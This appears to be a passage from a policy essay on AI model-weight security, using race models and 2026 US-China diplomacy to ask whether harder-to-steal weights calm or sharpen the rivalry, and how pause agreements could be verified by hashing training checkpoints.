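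One failed attack would prove little. If 14 independent attempts all failed, the developer could be 95% confident that such an attack succeeds less than 20% of the time, which earns the lowest score on RAND's scale. Those attempts would cost up to $14 million for SL3 and $140 million for SL4, less than the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A company could start with a few attempts, since even one success would show that it had not reached the level. Testing SL5 in the same way would cost up to $14 billion, so nobody is likely to do it.

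The testers could not legally do everything a spy can. For example, they could offer staff fake bribes with the company's permission, but could not threaten anyone's family. A company that passes the test might therefore still lose its weights to a ruthless state, though failing it does reveal a serious weakness.

At least one outside reviewer has already been given deep access to a developer's confidential information and publicly disagreed with the developer. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its risk report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether the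 redactions affected its conclusions.

The same terms would suit a test of weight security. The testers could publish the class of attacker, the number of attempts and successes, and how long the developer took to notice each one, while keeping the flaws secret until the developer had fixed them. They would have to repeat the test whenever a developer moved its best model to new data centres.

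## Whether tighter security calms or sharpens the rivalry

A developer that passed a realistic test of its weight security would have made its own country safer. The effect on a rival government is harder to judge. The rival would lose an inexpensive way to catch up, and perhaps its best source of information about what the developer was building. It might race harder, or it might find an agreement easier to reach.

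### A lock and what it hides

Weight security favours defence on Jervis's first variable, the offence-defence balance, because it makes theft harder and harms nobody. His second variable, whether an observer can tell defensive and offensive postures apart, is more of a problem. Isolated computers, vetted staff and silence about results would suit a company protecting a product as well as a state preparing to dominate its rivals.

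Some measures hide much more than others.

| Measure | What it protects | What a rival can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| **Output limits, two-person approval, tamper-resistant hardware** | The weights | Very little, unless it was already inside the network |
| **Keeping the best model for internal use** | The weights and the outputs | What the best model can do |
| **Compartments, and limits on publication and travel** | The methods | Where the research is heading, and who is doing it |

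A developer could adopt everything in the first row and still publish its test results. But the strictest limits on outgoing data are practical only for a model with few users, so strong security tends to come with secrecy.

### A prize worth keeping

If a rival can easily steal the winning model, winning the race is worth less and losing it does less harm. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, but a loser who steals the winner's model takes half the value and leaves the winner the other half. If the loser succeeds two times in three, the winner can expect 2/3 and the loser 1/3. With perfect security, they get 1 and 0. The difference between winning and losing is then three times as large, so both sides have more reason to cut corners to come first.

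This argument depends on stolen weights being valuable. A losing rival without the chips to run them expects little from theft, so better security changes its incentives less.

Secrecy can also make a rival assume the worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives an example from the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the race, but he offered no proof. The US Air Force believed him and estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, so the Americans sped up their own programme. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965, the Americans had more than 1,000. An AI developer that boasts about an internal model without letting outsiders test it could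 lead rivals to overestimate it in the same way.

### A lead worth spending

A leader that expects its weights to be stolen cannot count on keeping its lead, so it has little time for a pause. If its weights are secure, it can better estimate how long its rival needs to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is a quick way to catch up, so preventing it may also keep a second dangerous system out of use.

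Agreements between rivals also depend on good security. If two governments agree to keep a dangerous model out of use, a criminal who steals either government's copy can defeat the agreement even if neither government cheats. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt, treat security as one of the main ways to control AI development, alongside control of computing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader can offer that bargain only if it can share some things and keep others secret.

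In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how much warning a leader would have if its rival broke an agreement to pause. In the main example, the follower is six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Once the leader pauses, this knowledge runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It would need longer if less knowledge spread.

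The warning time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. If computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a country that cheated after two years could draw level in 5.7 months. With less warning, each side needs more monitoring to deter the other, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, but the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long.

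These figures describe an invented scenario and don't account for theft of the paused model itself, which could reduce a year's warning to almost nothing.

### What happens when rivals can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how knowledge of a rival affects the risks that developers take. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

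A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows even its own capability, because both choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2, so weaker teams take less care. The stronger team always wins, so the winner's safety level is low only when both teams are weak. The overall risk of disaster in this case is 33%.

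If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its lead, D. It picks a safety level of

s = D / e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that D is 0.4 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.8. The follower could overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 0.4, so the follower has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by undercutting it. With e = 1 and µ = 2, close matches are common enough to raise the overall risk to 42%.

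The model does not include theft, but its formulas can be applied to the earlier example. If the loser steals the weights two times in three, losing is worth half as much as winning, so e is 0.5. Perfect security raises e to 1. The table gives the risk of disaster in each case, with µ still at 2.

| | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| **The loser steals the weights two times in three** | 19% | 23% |
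| **The weights are secure** | 33% | 42% |

The table assumes that theft happens after the race is over, and in that case security makes the race more dangerous because it raises the stakes. Theft during the race also shrinks the leader's lead. By the formula, if security doubles e, the leader can increase safety only if its lead more than doubles.

If theft has cut the leader's lead from 0.9 to 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. Perfect security restores the lead to 0.9 and raises e to 1, so safety rises to 0.9. If theft has only cut the lead from 0.5 to 0.4, safety starts at 0.8, and perfect security lowers it to 0.5 with the same rise in e.

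Tighter security therefore calms the race if theft mainly helps the follower keep up, and sharpens it if theft mainly makes losing bearable. The first case seems closer to the present, when companies release one model after another and nobody has won for good. The second would matter more if both governments came to believe that the race could be won for good and that its end was near.

### When luck matters

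Knowing a rival's capability does not always raise the risk, even in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If e and µ are both 0.5, skimping on safety matters more than skill. The risk is then 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows its rival's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but add luck. The state with the higher score is now more likely to win without being certain to. If its score is higher by k, it wins with probability

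1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose that two states have equal scores and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. If m is 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, which is hardly worth the extra risk of disaster. If m is 20, the chance rises to 88%. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

The two papers therefore differ because a small advantage matters more in one model than in the other. When Armstrong's teams discover that they are close, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race, so both keep cutting. When luck plays a large enough part, such a cut gains little, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less hard. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, knowing a rival's capability raises the risk only if m is above about 6. When m is 6, a safety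 cut of 0.1 by one of two equal states raises its chance of winning to 65%.

They illustrate the result with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Low risk. *South Africa's nuclear programme.* | High risk. *The American missile build-up.* |
| **Capabilities known** | High risk. *The space race after Sputnik.* | Low risk. *States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.* |

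The cases give the theory limited support. South Africa built six bombs in secret without setting off a race, but it was always far behind both superpowers, so it is a poor example of a "small gap". The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, which shows that seeing a close rival can speed up a race. However, a failed satellite launch endangers few people, so the case is weak evidence about disasters.

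American and Chinese developers are probably close, and each can test the other's public models, so AI most resembles the space race. Whether this situation is dangerous depends on how decisive a lead would be. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide everything, which gives him a good reason to want capabilities kept secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Anyone who agrees with them should be more willing to let rivals see each other's progress.

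Both models assume that a state's guesses about its rival are right on average, so they leave out errors like the missile estimate of the 1950s. They also leave out agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments' behaviour gives some evidence of how each interprets the other's precautions. In July 2026, American officials talked about investigating and perhaps sanctioning Chinese companies for distillation. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

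The three American security agencies published their accusations of industrial-scale copying on 8 September, and the ministry answered the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a normal practice and accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. It offered talks but threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* carries a fuller text, in which the ministry also complained that the United States, by using security agencies, had tied the interests of individual companies to national security. Beijing may therefore see a measure as government policy when an American company regards it as protecting its product.

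In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Washington may see such advice as secrecy around a serious national effort. American senators have since asked companies how many of their Chinese employees have access to model weights, which Beijing may see as equally unfriendly.

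Even so, the two presidents agreed at the White House in late September to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in wording, with the Americans calling the technology "super intelligence". Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

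At that meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, and that Trump had rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

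### Spiral or deterrence

The two governments' statements fit the spiral model quite well, since the United States describes its measures as protection from theft and China describes the same measures as a bid for hegemony. Their actions fit it less well. Under that model, the accusations of 8 September should have damaged relations, but the summit went ahead about two weeks later. The sanctions over the Ding case in October did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting either.

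According to the ministry's statement of 9 September, the two leaders had already agreed to hold talks. American firmness therefore does not deserve the credit for the dialogue that a simple deterrence account might give it. The earlier accusations did not stop the copying either, which according to Anthropic continued into July, although the United States had threatened much more than it had done.

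Chip policy is an even poorer test because the United States has moved in both directions. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. But Bessent's remarks in November suggest that the limits on the best chips will stay. The Chinese government could read this mix as reassurance or as an attempt to keep China dependent and behind.

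Glaser's idea of a greedy but insecure state probably describes China's position better than either model. Chinese companies gain from copying regardless of what their government fears, and the government has reason to fear losing access to chips and models. Firm action against copying makes sense with such a rival, but so does reassurance about how the United States intends to use its lead. The dialogue has so far offered little such reassurance.

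### Checking a rival without seeing its weights

Two states could keep their weights secure and still show each other that they were honouring an agreement. Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, each side would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Counting chips shows how much a country could train, but not what it is training. To find out, an inspector has to examine the training run, which no developer will allow if it means handing over the weights.

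Hashes could help an inspector check a training run without receiving the model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer could save its model at regular points during training and give the inspector only the hashes of those copies and the training data. The inspector would later choose stretches of the run at random, and a machine inside the developer's building would repeat each stretch and report only whether the result matched. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 125 bytes, which is far too little to leak a model.

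Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has lied about ten of them. Repeating 100 stretches chosen at random gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one lie and takes a tenth of the original run's computing. Raising the chance to 95% requires repeating about 260 stretches.

Checking a hash shows a rival whether a developer kept its word but reveals little about how strong the developer's model is. It therefore gives a close competitor less temptation to cut corners than what Armstrong's teams learn about each other's capabilities. It could also supply some of the visibility that MAIM needs without leaving a network open to thieves.

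The technical limits are serious, however. As with checks on a model's answers, the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches caused by rounding differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. Training is also difficult to separate from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers. An agreement that limited training would therefore have to cover some of the machines that serve the public.

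Both sides also have to trust the machine that repeats the training. It must not leak the weights or the training code, and it must report its results accurately even though it stands in a building that the inspected country controls. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which forged chips' signed statements, matter even more here because the building's owner is the party an inspector has to worry about. The two sides could pick one machine at random from a batch and take the others apart to look for tampering, but they would still need seals and cameras to protect the chosen one.

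None of these checks would find a training run on chips that a country had not declared. To find one, inspectors would need records of chip production and sales, data on electricity use, and ordinary spying. Gan's calculation also leaves out the risk of exposing other secrets to inspectors, which might lead a government to refuse inspections at data centres that also serve its armed forces.

### What would favour either side

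If tighter security calms the rivalry, a developer whose model weights become much harder to steal should use some of its lead to work on safety, and its rivals should show no sign of a new crash programme. The developer might, for example, test a finished model for several extra months and say that it could do so because it no longer feared theft. Anthropic's six-week delay is not yet evidence of this, since the company is spending much of that time on the security itself.

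If tighter security sharpens the rivalry, the Chinese government might take direct control of its leading laboratories or suddenly shift chips and money to them. Its hackers might also switch from looking for weights to targeting the power and cooling systems of data centres. Katzke and Futerman fear that a rival that cannot copy a project may try to stop it.

If a rival changes its behaviour after a developer tightens security, the timing alone would not prove that the security was the cause. Developers tend to tighten security when they have a better model to protect, so the rival might be reacting to the model. Researchers could compare its response with how it reacted to similar advances that came without new security, although there would be few such cases.

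China has so far complained publicly about sanctions, chips and access to American models more than about the security around model weights. This is weak evidence that tighter security does not worsen the rivalry, since governments are unlikely to complain openly that they cannot steal something. The leading American companies are also reportedly still at or below SL3, so Chinese intelligence may not yet have encountered security it cannot get past. China's reaction when that happens will be much better evidence.
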